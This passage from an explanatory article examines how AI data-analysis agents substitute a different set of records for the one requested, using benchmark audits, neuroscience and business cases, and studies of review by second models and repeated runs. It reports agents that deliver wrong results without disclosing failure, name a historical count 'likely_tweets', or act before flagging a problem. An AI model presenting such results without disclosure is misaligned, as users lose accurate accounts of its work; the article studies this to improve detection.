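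So the objection is partly right about the scoring, but it doesn't account for most of the failures. Without a warning, Opus 5.5 noticed 49% of the flaws but scored 40% for withholding a query. The nine-point gap is roughly the share of altered questions where it recognized a problem and answered anyway. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap was 14 points. Even if all those answers offered a sensible proxy, both models still failed to mention the flaw in more than half of the altered questions.

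A refusal is also better when an action follows before anyone can read the explanation. In one task that Liu and colleagues describe, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An analysis that automatically sends reminders to "inactive patients" carries the same risk if the agent has only laboratory records as a proxy for inactivity, because the reminders would go out before anyone read its note about the proxy.

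A proxy is also of little use if no one knows how it relates to the requested set. Serious allergies are a subset of all allergies, so an analyst can treat the count of all allergies as an upper limit on the count of serious ones. The number of websites ending in .io doesn't set any such limit on the number of companies in a country.

### What a disclosed proxy should include

A useful answer identifies what is missing, what the agent used in its place, and which way the result is likely to be wrong. For the direction of the error, the agent can start from how the two sets relate:

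| The used set is | A count will be | An average or percentage will be |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Too low | Too high if the missing members have lower values, too low if they have higher ones |
| Too wide | Too high | Too high if the extra members have higher values, too low if they have lower ones |
| Overlapping | Too high or too low | Too high or too low |
| Different in kind | Unknown without a crosswalk | Unknown without a crosswalk |

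If the agent can't determine the direction of the error, it should report that, because a confident guess would add a second unsupported claim to the first.

Sometimes it can also calculate limits. Suppose a user asks for the average rate of access to electricity across the 12 countries of a region, counting each country equally, and the data covers nine of them with an average of 70%. Each missing rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so the true average lies between these two values:

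- Lowest possible: (9 × 70 + 3 × 0) / 12 = 52.5%
- Highest possible: (9 × 70 + 3 × 100) / 12 = 77.5%

The agent could then answer:

> I can't calculate the average for all 12 countries because three have no data. The other nine average 70%. The missing countries are among the poorest in the region, so the true average is probably lower. It must be between 52.5% and 77.5%.

The user can accept the range, look for the three missing figures, or decide that the range is too wide. The same calculation works for any measure with a known minimum and maximum, but not for average income, which has no fixed upper limit. For income, the agent could give only the likely direction.

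Other answers need just a sentence or two. For the certified cars, the agent could write, "I couldn't find a filter for certified pre-owned cars, so these are 21 used cars. Some may not be certified, so you would need to check each listing."

The label should also appear next to the number, since people copy figures into slides and spreadsheets without the surrounding text. When Lin and colleagues asked for the number of tweets likely to appear next Wednesday, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash explained that the database held only past data and couldn't support a forecast. It then counted the tweets from past Wednesdays and named the column "likely_tweets". Anyone who saw only the table would have taken the count for a forecast. A name such as "past_wednesday_tweets" would have made the substitution clear in the table too.

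## How often do complete AI analyses use the wrong set?

No published study appears to have measured how often AI systems silently substitute one entity set for another. Measuring this directly would require establishing, for each task, which set the user wanted, which set the code used, and whether the agent mentioned the difference. Some existing studies count wrong sets together with other errors, and others describe individual wrong sets in detail but can't show how common they are.

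Mahmud and Kandogan studied single queries and found that 153 of 236 computed the wrong concept. In a complete analysis, the agent also has to find the files, combine them and deliver a finished result. These extra steps give it more chances to use the wrong set, but also more chances to notice and correct a mistake.

### Silent errors in 1,054 tasks

The closest figure comes from Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*. They audited the failures of DS-STAR, a data agent that summarizes the available files, writes a plan, runs code, and checks the plan against the results over several rounds. They ran it on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with tasks from three benchmarks:

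- **KramaBench** has 104 tasks that use large, mixed collections of files from six fields, including archaeology, law and wildfire research.
- **DA-Code** has 500 tasks in data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis.
- **DABStep** has 450 tasks about financial data.

DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of the 1,054 tasks. In 405 of those, it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure. It delivered nothing in 84 tasks, which is obvious to the user. The 405 silent errors made up 41.8% of the 970 results it delivered.

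Yan and colleagues gave each silent error one main category. Converting their percentages to numbers gives roughly the following:

| Main error | Share of delivered results | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 171 |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 120 |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output, or fabricated data | 11.8% | 114 |

Wrong scope or selection was the most common category of silent error, with 171 cases. That is 42% of all silent errors but 16% of all tasks, so anyone quoting the result needs to give the denominator. For a user who has just received an answer, the relevant figure is 17.6%.

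### Why 17.6% is not the rate of wrong sets

Yan and colleagues don't define "scope or selection" in detail or say who assigned the categories. The name is broad enough to include errors that leave the entity set unchanged. For example, an agent asked for the average fee per merchant might use the right merchants but average their refunds instead.

Some wrong-set errors may also be counted in other categories. In one example from the audit, an agent combined two tables with a plain JOIN, which ran without an error but dropped an entire year. This left the wrong set of years, but someone sorting the errors could reasonably call it a wrong transformation.

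Another agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It didn't specify how to pair the rows, so the database paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned 25 rows instead of five. Both lists still had the right members, but the pairing was wrong, and counting the rows would also give the wrong number of entries.

The audit is therefore compatible with different rates. If a third of the scope and selection errors involved a wrong set, and no errors in other categories did, the rate would be about 6% of delivered results. If every scope, selection and transformation error involved a wrong set, it would be 30%.

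The true rate could be higher than the audit found, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero and missed any that earned partial credit but used the wrong set for the rest of the answer. It could also be lower, because the audit counted an error as silent if the agent didn't report a failure. An agent that wrote "average across merchants with at least one payment" would have disclosed its set, and a careful reader could have objected, but its wrong answer could still count as a silent error.

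Choosing the wrong files accounts for only part of DS-STAR's lost score on KramaBench. It scored 0.484 out of 1 when it had to find the files and 0.580 when the researchers supplied the right ones. Human experts scored 0.768, so the tasks are hard for people too, but the scores don't show how often the experts' wrong answers came from using the wrong set.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is not among the strongest models, and a better one would probably make fewer of these errors. DS-STAR's KramaBench score rose only modestly with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 0.484 to 0.530, and Yan and colleagues don't break down silent errors for that model. DS-STAR was also the most reliable of the six existing agents they tested, delivering nothing or making a silent error in 46.4% of tasks, compared with 83% for the worst agent.

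The researchers had an interest in finding faults in DS-STAR because they were presenting a competing system. But they applied the same audit to their own system and still found scope and selection errors in 15.6% of delivered results.

### Planes, sessions and missing mice

A test with neuroscience data shows more clearly which sets agents used, because the researchers counted the animals, recording sessions, trials and neurons in each result. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave agents the data, code and text of eight published studies of mouse brains. The agents had to convert each study's data into a common format so that a program could learn to use a mouse's brain activity to predict its behavior or the experimental conditions. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, and Codex, running on GPT-5.4, each attempted every dataset three times.

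The agents' unusually detailed instructions required them to keep notes from the start, read the original code, compare the numbers in the data with those in the paper, and try a small sample before converting everything. All 48 runs produced a converted dataset, but only 11 matched the researchers' own solution on every outcome measure, including the counts and the accuracy of the predictions.

That standard is strict, and some of the mismatches were defensible. In two of the datasets, some trials had missing or unusable data, for example because a camera had lost track of the mouse. The researchers kept those trials in a separate category, while the agents left them out. This changes the set of trials, but Zhang and Branson describe it as a different decision rather than a technical failure.

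They therefore also rated the 1,236 individual choices that agents made. One evaluator marked 159 (13%) as incorrect or concerning and the other marked 154, with 95 choices marked by both. Their disagreement about the other marked choices shows that even experts can find it hard to decide whether an agent has made a mistake.

The example closest to silent substitution comes from the Allen Brain Observatory, a large public collection of brain recordings. Some of its microscopes record a single layer of the brain, called an imaging plane, and others record up to eight planes at once. Each plane has its own file. A table lists an identifier for each plane and one for its session, and planes recorded together share a session identifier.

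The task required one entry per session. In all six runs, the agent made one entry per plane and treated it as a session. The column for planes is called "ophys_experiment_id", and in many other datasets an experiment and a session are the same thing. But every agent wrote in its notes that they were different here, so a scientist who read the notes could reasonably have concluded that the agent had handled the difference correctly.

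Sessions with more planes get more weight in an average, just as patients with more blood tests do when an analysis counts tests instead of patients. Neurons that the microscope recorded together also end up in separate entries, so an analysis can no longer examine them as a group.

A session count would not necessarily reveal the problem, because two mistakes can shift it in opposite directions. One of the Claude runs treated planes as sessions, which can only increase the count, but it produced 14% fewer entries than the 236 sessions in the reference solution. It must also have left out at least 34 sessions.

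### Do newer models choose better sets?

Zhang and Branson repeated the test with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, using revised instructions that addressed some of the earlier failures. The ratings of individual choices improved, and the best setup averaged 91%, but some of the sets were as wrong as before. The table gives the size of the agent's set divided by the size of the reference set, so 1.00 means they have the same number of members. Each cell lists three runs.

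| Study and unit | Number in the reference | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual corridor, neurons | 4.1 million | 1.14, 1.00, 1.14 | 0.07, 0.09, 0.03 | 1.00, 0.04, 0.04 | 1.14, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Licking task, sessions | 44 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.27, 1.00 | 0.27, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 |
| Decision-making task, neurons | 72,417 | 7.39, 6.68, 8.22 | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 | 0.87, 0.87, 1.01 | 8.28, 1.01, 8.28 |

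In the virtual-corridor study, GPT-5.4 discarded more than 90% of the neurons in every run. GPT-5.6 no longer did this. The earlier Claude model had kept all the neurons, but Opus 5 discarded more than 90% of them in two of its three runs. In the licking study, four of the six newer runs kept only 12 of the 44 sessions and seven of the 14 mice. Only one of the six older runs had lost as much data.

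The decision-making study shows the opposite error. Five of the twelve runs kept roughly seven to eight times as many neurons as the reference solution, most likely because the agent didn't apply the quality filter that separates clear recordings from poor ones. Most of the extra neurons didn't belong in the requested set, although a user might think more data is better.

GPT-5.4 had some reason to discard neurons. The original virtual-corridor paper selected particular neurons for some analyses, and the instructions told agents to match the paper's processing. Zhang and Branson wanted the full population because their task was more general. The request was arguably open to interpretation, and GPT-5.4 used a different filter in each of its three runs. Zhang and Branson rated two of the filters "concerning" and only the third, which removed the primary visual cortex entirely, "incorrect".

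The run that removed the primary visual cortex kept 2.5% of the neurons, but a program trained on its data predicted the mouse's position about twice as accurately as one trained on the reference data. A user who judged the three runs by their predictions would have chosen the one with the least suitable set of neurons.

### What the neuroscience errors have in common

Zhang and Branson sorted the faulty choices by cause and found that most came from decisions about how to interpret or process the data, while few were simple coding failures. Two of their categories are closely related to using the wrong set. Filtering errors concern which trials, neurons or sessions an agent includes, and assumption errors occur when an agent acts on an unchecked belief about the data.

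Many assumption errors are about what a value or column means, not about membership. In one study, +1 meant the mouse had chosen left. All three Claude runs assumed it meant right, so they used the correct set of trials but reversed the mouse's choice in each one. In another study, four of six runs assumed a column named "R" meant the mouse had licked to the right, but the column recorded the side on which the mouse was supposed to lick.

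Most errors varied between runs. For more than 20% of subtasks, an agent's three attempts differed by at least one grade on the five-point scale. For about 5%, they differed by three grades, meaning one attempt matched the reference and another was incorrect. Only a small group of subtasks, including the one about planes and sessions, produced errors in every run.

A rate such as 17.6% therefore describes how likely a wrong result is in a single run. The agent doesn't necessarily fail on the same 17.6% of tasks every time, so a user might get the right set from one request and the wrong set from an identical one later.

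Well-organized data didn't clearly help. Four of the eight datasets came in a standard format or with official software for reading the data, but agents performed no better on them overall. They often ignored the official software and read the files directly. When required to use it, they did so in nearly all runs, but their results didn't improve significantly.

### 9,073 records instead of 11,838

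The neuroscience agents had a paper that explained the data, but in business analysis the user may provide only a question and some tables, so the agent has to plan how to select the relevant records. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended business questions. It also included 110 tasks in which agents designed, built or changed data systems.

For one question, the agent had to select records by education requirement. The data had a column for this, and the agent filtered on it correctly. But some relevant records stated their requirements only in the job description, which the agent never searched. It analyzed 9,073 records instead of the correct 11,838.

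The analysis left out at least 2,765 records, or 23% of the requested set. If some of the 9,073 records it used didn't belong, it left out even more. The omission could bias the result, since employers who describe their requirements in a paragraph may differ from those who fill in a form. If the missing jobs paid $10,000 more on average than the included ones, the average salary would come out about $2,300 too low.

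This is a typical way to get a set that is too narrow. Filtering the structured column takes one line of code, while searching the descriptions requires rules for different wordings. Nothing in the column shows that it is incomplete, and 9,073 records look like enough for an analysis.

Lei and colleagues classify this as a planning error because the agent's plan did not include searching the descriptions. Planning and preparation errors averaged about 21% of the failures in the business questions. This figure doesn't measure how often completed analyses use the wrong set, because it is a share of failures and a plan can be poor for many other reasons.

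It isn't an upper limit either, because some errors in the choice of unit fall under execution, the largest category at about 59%. In one such case, an agent calculated each sales channel's average unit price by weighting every listed price equally, when the question required weighting by revenue. If sales at $10 brought in $9,000 and sales at $20 brought in $1,000, the unweighted average would be $15 and the weighted average $11.

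In another DAComp failure, a small error in the set of accounts spread to the final report. A company had two advertising accounts, which had spent $10,000 and $15,000. A table of account records marked two versions of the first account as current, so when the next step joined the accounts to their spending, the $10,000 appeared twice. The final report showed total spending of $35,000 instead of $25,000, and an average per account of $17,500 instead of $12,500.

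A manager who opened the final report would see two accounts, as expected. The duplicate was in a table two steps earlier, which the manager would have no reason to inspect.

DAComp's scores are now mainly historical. The best model on the English version, GPT-5, scored about 51 out of 100 on the business questions. The two set errors are still useful examples because neither depends on a weakness specific to older models. In both cases, the code was valid and the data contained what the agent needed.

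### Map problems from practitioners

Researchers wrote the business questions in DAComp, so those questions may not represent what people ask at work. Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built *GISAgentBench* from questions that professionals had posted on GIS Stack Exchange, a forum for users of geographic information systems (software for storing and analyzing maps). They selected and adapted 349 tasks from about 110,000 discussions, and moved each problem to a different place with new data so that a model couldn't repeat an answer from its training data.

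A task might ask which borough contains each address in New York, or what share of the land near each census tract is parkland. The agents had 128 tools, and the reference solutions averaged about 12 steps. An answer counted as correct only if the output file matched the reference within a set tolerance.

The best of six models completed 32.7% of the tasks, or about 114 of 349. Most models came close to the right output even when they failed. They reproduced shapes and locations much more reliably than numerical values or complete sets of rows. Each row represents a place or object, so an answer with missing rows left some of them out.

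This is direct evidence of missing members, but it doesn't show at what stage they were lost. An agent could calculate over the right census tracts and then drop a few when saving the file. It could also output every tract but use the wrong parks to calculate each percentage, so the values would be wrong even though no rows were missing.

Experts also marked each task in advance with the problems that often mislead human analysts. All but 16 of the tasks had at least one:

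| Problem | Tasks | How it can change the set |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched coordinate systems | 244 | Places appear in the wrong position, so a search selects the wrong ones |
| Unclear boundaries | 180 | Objects on the edge may or may not count |
| Faulty or overlapping shapes | 113 | One place may count twice or disappear |
| Cells without data | 90 | An average may include placeholder values |
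| Mismatched units | 47 | A search may cover too large or too small an area |

The first and third problems in the table did the most damage. Two maps can record positions in different ways, for example in degrees and in meters. If an agent compares them without converting, the code still runs, but a search for addresses inside a borough may return the wrong addresses or none at all.

Unclear boundaries leave a request open to more than one reading. If 90 buildings lie entirely within a flood zone and 12 cross its edge, "buildings in the flood zone" could mean 90 or 102.

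The 67.3% failure rate is a very loose upper limit on wrong sets in the best agent's output, because a slightly inaccurate number or a badly formatted column also counts as a failure. The tasks are harder than everyday map work because they come from forum posts, which people write when they are stuck, and Pothuri and colleagues removed questions that needed only a single operation. They also adjusted a few datasets so that the expected problem still occurred.

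In other ways, the test was easier than real work. Every task was solvable with the tools provided, so an agent never had to recognize that the requested set was unavailable. The instructions also specified the output file, its columns and its coordinate system, which a colleague's request might leave out. The scoring covers files and steps, so it can't show whether an agent that dropped some places told the user.

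### How the figures compare

Only the DS-STAR audit gives a rate for a large and varied group of tasks while separating scope and selection errors from other errors. The neuroscience counts measure the wrong-set error more directly, but each describes a handful of runs on one dataset. The figures also have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Figure | Task | Model | What the researchers counted | How close it comes |
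|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6% of 970 delivered results | Varied data analysis | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in DS-STAR | Silent errors of scope or selection (Yan and colleagues) | Fairly close, but includes other selection errors and may miss wrong sets in other categories |
| 13% of 1,236 choices | Converting data from eight mouse studies | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Choices that one evaluator marked incorrect or concerning (Zhang and Branson) | Loose, since many concern timing or processing |
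| 6 of 6 runs | Grouping recordings in one of those studies | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Runs that treated planes as sessions | Very close, but only one dataset |
| 4 of 6 runs | Converting data from the licking study | Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 | Runs that kept 12 of 44 sessions | Close, but doesn't show what the agent disclosed |
| 9,073 records instead of 11,838 | One business question | Not named | Records in a single failed analysis (Lei and colleagues) | A clear case of a set that is too narrow, but not a rate |
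| About 21% of failures | Open-ended business questions | Models from 2025 | Planning and preparation errors | Loose, and not a share of all analyses |
| 67.3% of 349 tasks | Map analysis | Best of six models | Output files that didn't match the reference (Pothuri and colleagues) | Very loose, since any kind of error counts |

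## Would a reader, a second model or a second run notice?

A reader who sees only the result has little evidence that the analysis used the wrong set. The wrong value can fall in the normal range and carry the right label, as with the averages over blood tests and over patients, and the code that produced it can be neat.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2. The right answer is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now marks the state at the start of each site's identifier. A person who knows the organization would distrust a count of 2. If the change had happened last spring, the count might have been 190,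 which is much easier to believe.

### Error messages and wrong values

An agent sees every intermediate result, so it has more chances to notice a problem than the user does. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking, share trading and file management. In most trials, one tool call failed once. In a loud failure, the agent got an error message because the tool had timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter name. In a quiet failure, the call seemed to succeed but returned wrong content, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list that lacked an item.

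| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The 58.8% overstates how well agents detected quiet failures. Agents also objected to more than a quarter of the results that were fine, so they would probably have objected in some of the quiet-failure trials even without the fault. The wrong value raised the objection rate by only 32 points. Frequent false alarms also make objections less useful. If 10 of every 100 results were wrong, agents with these rates would object to about 6 of the wrong results and 24 of the right ones, so only one objection in five would be correct.

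A language model classified each agent's next message by whether the agent treated the result as a problem, and its labels matched a human coder's 86% of the time. These rates reflect only what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed something but didn't mention it counts as not having noticed.

Among the quiet failures, the list with a missing item is the closest to a wrong set, but Kraishan gives only one rate for all of them. A wrong set may be harder to notice than most, because some altered values contradicted what the agent already knew, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity, while the average age of the wrong patients may not contradict anything. The tool also caused the fault in this test, whereas an agent that picks the wrong table gets back exactly the data it requested.

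Telling the agents to check after every call whether the result was as expected didn't help. In Kraishan's test, the share of quiet failures they noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6% with this instruction. This part of the test covered only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of problems noticed was 9.3 percentage points lower for models that reason at length before answering than for the ordinary versions of the same models, although the difference was clearest in one of the three model families.

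### The right amount for the wrong store

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) used a test called ToxicBench to see whether agents go back to the source. In one example, a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but a program between the agent and its tool changes the name to Store A and keeps the figure. The source table stays intact. Most tables in the test have no more than 12 rows, so an agent could read a whole table in one call.

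Tao and Yin ran three models in three agent frameworks. The table gives average rates for runs in which the agent received an altered result. "Corrected" means that the agent checked or pointed out a discrepancy and then gave the right answer.

| What the program altered | Checked | Corrected | Accepted the wrong answer without checking or objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name attached to a value | 21% | 21% | 55% |
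| Which group was treated and which was the control | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| The size of a total, average or rate | 21% | 22% | 62% |
| The description of the data, replaced by an outdated one | 67% | 65% | 33% |

When the program swapped a name, agents rarely checked, but those that did seem to have nearly always found the right answer. Testing whether $450,000 is reasonable can't reveal this error, because the amount is correct. The agent has to look up which store it belongs to.

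When an agent swaps a store's name, the comparison covers the right stores, so the entity set is correct. The test is still relevant because an agent that doesn't check which store earned $450,000 may also not check whether a row is a patient or a blood test.

A second attempt can help if it gets better evidence. In a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 118 tasks, a program altered only the first suitable result, and one attempt still gave the right answer 89% of the time. Starting again and keeping the second answer raised this to 100%, but the second attempt usually saw correct data. Asking the model to review its first answer gave 90%, though some of that gap may come from the automatic scoring. When people marked a sample of 20 tasks, both methods scored 100%.

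Tao and Yin then controlled what the second attempt would see. They took 24 tasks from public datasets on penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, and ran each second attempt twice:

| Second attempt | Correct value returned | Same wrong value returned |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 48 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |
| Review the first answer | 47 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |

The agents could still have found the right answer in the last column, either from the raw rows, which were intact, or by dividing a sum by a count to check an average. None of the 96 attempts got a result in either way. An agent that reruns a query on the wrong table is in a similar position, because it will get the same answer.

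### What people notice

People reviewing an agent's work often face a long record of code and messages. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to build prediction models with an agent, such as one to forecast which customers would cancel a subscription. Five saw the raw record, five used an earlier tool that summarized the work and displayed warnings, and five used MUSE, which displayed similar warnings and also let them question, verify or revise a step directly.

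The agents delivered results that looked complete but rested on questionable assumptions or unsuitable data processing more often than they crashed or made syntax errors, which they rarely did. Participants succeeded in 5 of 10 tasks with the raw record and in 9 of 10 with each of the other two tools. In all seven failures, participants used the full 30 minutes allowed, so these rates may reflect speed as much as the ability to notice errors.

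Users left most of the warnings they saw unfixed. Both groups saw roughly seven or eight warnings per person, but MUSE users fixed an average of 2.8 and users of the earlier tool fixed 0.8. MUSE users also trusted their results more, even though both groups succeeded equally often.

Chen and colleagues describe a warning that could expose a wrong entity set. In their invented scenario, an agent deletes every row with a missing value, which removes each product's early sales records in each store. MUSE flags the deletion and gives the option to keep those rows.

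But participants rarely acted on warnings about what the data meant. They requested seven revisions in response to warnings about how the agent had tested its model, and only two in response to warnings about the subject or structure of the data. The most common warning, 56% of all warnings, was that a script had used columns without checking that they existed. That check wouldn't catch a column like "region" that exists but might mean something different from what the script assumes.

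Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, found that people in marketing and sales missed serious flaws despite a bonus for the best reviewers and repeated warnings that the AI often made mistakes. They overlooked missing elements more often than explicit errors, which suggests that readers may also miss an entity set that is too narrow. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed when the explanation was in ordinary paragraphs, eight of nine when it was in separate steps, and four of nine when each step also listed alternative methods.

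### A second model's opinion

A second model can read the question and the query together, so it has a chance of noticing that they refer to different things. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared this with other signs that a query is correct. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct query gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing:

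| Sign of a correct query | Score |
|---|---|
| It runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| Repeated attempts return the same result | 0.61 |
| Repeated attempts produce the same query | 0.68 |
| Another model judges it correct | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Models from two companies judge it, combined | 0.82 |

The first row confirms that a successful run is no evidence that the query answers the question. Asking the model to review its own query raised accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet the model reported at least 90% confidence in nearly every revised query.

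Richardson's figures cover all kinds of errors, and the models are now old. The test also used BIRD's reference answers, so a judge that correctly objected to a row count could have lost points.

Different models also find partly different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted errors in code and documents written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. Two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining models.

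Adding more judges gives less reassurance than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives their worth in independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

### Five runs of the same request

Suppose a health inspector asks how many restaurants are open in the Harbor neighborhood. The license table has a ZIP code for each restaurant but no neighborhood, and it includes restaurants that have closed. The ZIP code covers all of Harbor and part of the next neighborhood. The inspector runs the request five times:

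| Run | Area used | Closed restaurants | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZIP code | Left out | 140 |
| 2 | ZIP code | Left out | 140 |
| 3 | ZIP code | Included | 165 |
| 4 | ZIP code | Left out | 140 |
| 5 | ZIP code | Left out | 140 |

The right answer is 96. The inspector learns about the closed restaurants from run 3, and a majority vote removes that error. But every run uses the ZIP code, so comparing the runs doesn't reveal that the area is wrong, and the majority answer is 140. Under one rule that Venkat and Anjali tested, a system can show an answer without a warning if at least four of five results match and no other check finds a problem.

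*ReToolSQL* (2026) argues for voting on the grounds that wrong queries tend to produce many different results while correct ones agree. This works when errors are independent. Suppose a model uses the wrong set in 30% of runs, always the same wrong set. If the runs err independently, a majority vote of five runs is wrong only 16% of the time, and at least one run disagrees with the others in 83% of requests. If the model instead misreads 30% of requests every time and never misreads the rest, the vote is wrong 30% of the time, as often as a single run, and the runs never disagree.

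Some errors vary between runs, but a model can also repeat the same error across runs. In the neuroscience tests most errors varied, but every run treated imaging planes as sessions, and in software repair some wrong fixes were nearly identical. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared models' trivia answers with three further attempts at the same questions. All three attempts repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) asked GPT-4.1 hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these aren't data questions, so the percentages may not carry over to data analysis with newer models.

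Disagreement doesn't prove an error either. In Kraishan's test, two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes AI analysts that made different but defensible choices of variables and methods when testing the same hypothesis. Repeating an analysis helps reveal such choices, but someone still has to decide which fit the question.

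*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two companies. A different model may avoid a misreading that the first one repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a second model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one older model consistently got wrong. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so a second model may help less as models improve.

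A different model would also have to work from the inspector's license table, which gives a ZIP code but no neighborhood. As Venkat and Anjali point out, agreement between runs can't supply a definition missing from the evidence. To get from 140 to 96, the inspector needs a map of Harbor and the restaurants' addresses.

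## Which automatic checks catch the wrong set?

To correct the restaurant count, the inspector needed a map, which the license table didn't contain. Automatic checks are most useful when they also bring in something the model didn't choose, such as an official list, an independent total or a few cases with known answers. There are seven main ones, roughly in the order that an analysis reaches them:

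1. Declare the requested set before computing anything.
2. Compare the members of the used set with an authoritative list.
3. Compare counts, such as the number of records before and after each step.
4. Test what one row stands for.
5. Measure how much of the requested set the data covers.
6. Test a sample with known answers.
7. Rerun the analysis under another partition, which is a different way of dividing the same things into groups.

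### Declaring the set and checking its members

Suppose a user asks how many software companies each country has, and an agent has a file of 1,000 company websites. The agent groups the sites by domain ending and finds 480 in .com, 170 in .de, 130 in .uk, 110 in .fr, 70 in .io and 40 in .eu.

Before grouping anything, the agent should write down what the user asked for, such as "companies, each assigned to the country of its head office". A reviewer could then see that the plan uses endings while the request concerns head offices. Dutta and Moharir propose a form for this called an execution contract. It has a field for the population ("active non-trial customers" in their revenue example), alongside the tables, filters and formulas the agent intends to use. They recommend that the agent normally fill it in before seeing any values, because an agent that has seen a result can adjust its description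 of the plan to fit.

A program can also require a complete declaration before it starts. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), which studies incomplete questions about tables, describes a component that lists the details each subject requires, such as a district. If the question doesn't name a district, the component asks the user for one. If the question does name one, the component checks that it exists in the data.

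For countries, the authoritative list is ISO 3166-1, the standard behind the national endings. A program that looks up each ending in the standard gets these results:

| Ending | Sites | In the standard? | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| .de and .fr | 280 | Yes | Mostly |
| .com | 480 | No | Yes, it belongs to no country |
| .eu | 40 | No | Yes, the European Union isn't a country |
| .uk | 130 | No, Britain's code is GB | No, it rejects a real country |
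| .io | 70 | Yes | No, many of its sites are elsewhere |

IANA manages domain endings, and its rules, *Qualifying top-level domain strings*, explain the exceptions. The European Union has a specially reserved code outside the main list. Britain and Ascension Island kept .uk and .ac, which predate the current rules. One line of code can fix .uk by translating it to GB. An agent that instead deletes every ending that fails the check would leave Britain out of the results.

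The list can also change. Murphy, a journalist who covers the domain industry, notes that .io could eventually be retired if Britain gives up the British Indian Ocean Territory as planned, although the treaty may never take effect. If the territory left the standard, a list check would start to reject .io even though the companies had not changed.

### Counts, rows and coverage

After removing the .com and .eu sites, the agent has 480 of its 1,000 sites left. The percentages won't show this loss, but the agent can detect it by comparing the two totals, which only requires keeping the first one. The comparison can't show whether the missing sites belonged in the analysis, and it can still miss errors when extra members offset missing ones, as with the badge holders.

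A short query tests what a row stands for:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(DISTINCT company_id) FROM sites;
```

If it returns 1,000 rows and 820 companies, some companies have several websites, and counting rows would overstate the number of companies.

For a join, a program can work out the answer from what a row stands for in each table. In the revenue and units example from Karayannidis, it takes the first table's description and adds whatever the second table has beyond the columns they share:

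(customer × channel × date) + product = customer × channel × product × date

The joined table is more detailed than either input, so the join will repeat both the revenue and the unit figures. Summing each table to one row per customer and date before joining prevents this.

Measuring coverage requires outside information. *ICANN85 ccTLD Market Session Trends*, a presentation with data from January 2026, compares national endings with alternatives such as .com. In the median country studied, the national ending had 49% of the domains held by people and organizations there. Among businesses on OpenStreetMap, a public map, 75% used their national ending. The agent could therefore have missed about half of the software companies or about a quarter, depending on whether they more closely resemble domain holders in general or businesses on the map.

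The ranking of countries could change because they may lose different shares of their companies. It would stay the same if every country lost half, but the presentation reports wide variation, with national domain endings stronger in Eastern Europe and .com a stronger competitor in some Western markets.

### A sample with known answers

The ending .io passes all of these checks. It is in the standard, none of its 70 sites are dropped, and each row can be a separate company. The coverage check doesn't catch the problem because it looks for missing companies, and .io adds extra ones. To catch it, the agent has to check the country of some sites in another source, such as a company register. If it looks up ten .io companies and finds none in the British Indian Ocean Territory, it can conclude that the ending doesn't identify the country.

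Comparing the number of sites with the number of residents would also expose extreme cases. According to webhosting.today's *Based on the Global Domain Report 2026 by InterNetX & Sedo* (2026), .ai passed one million registrations in January 2026, or about 60 for every resident of Anguilla. But it wouldn't expose .co, because Colombia has more than 50 million people and could plausibly have millions of websites.

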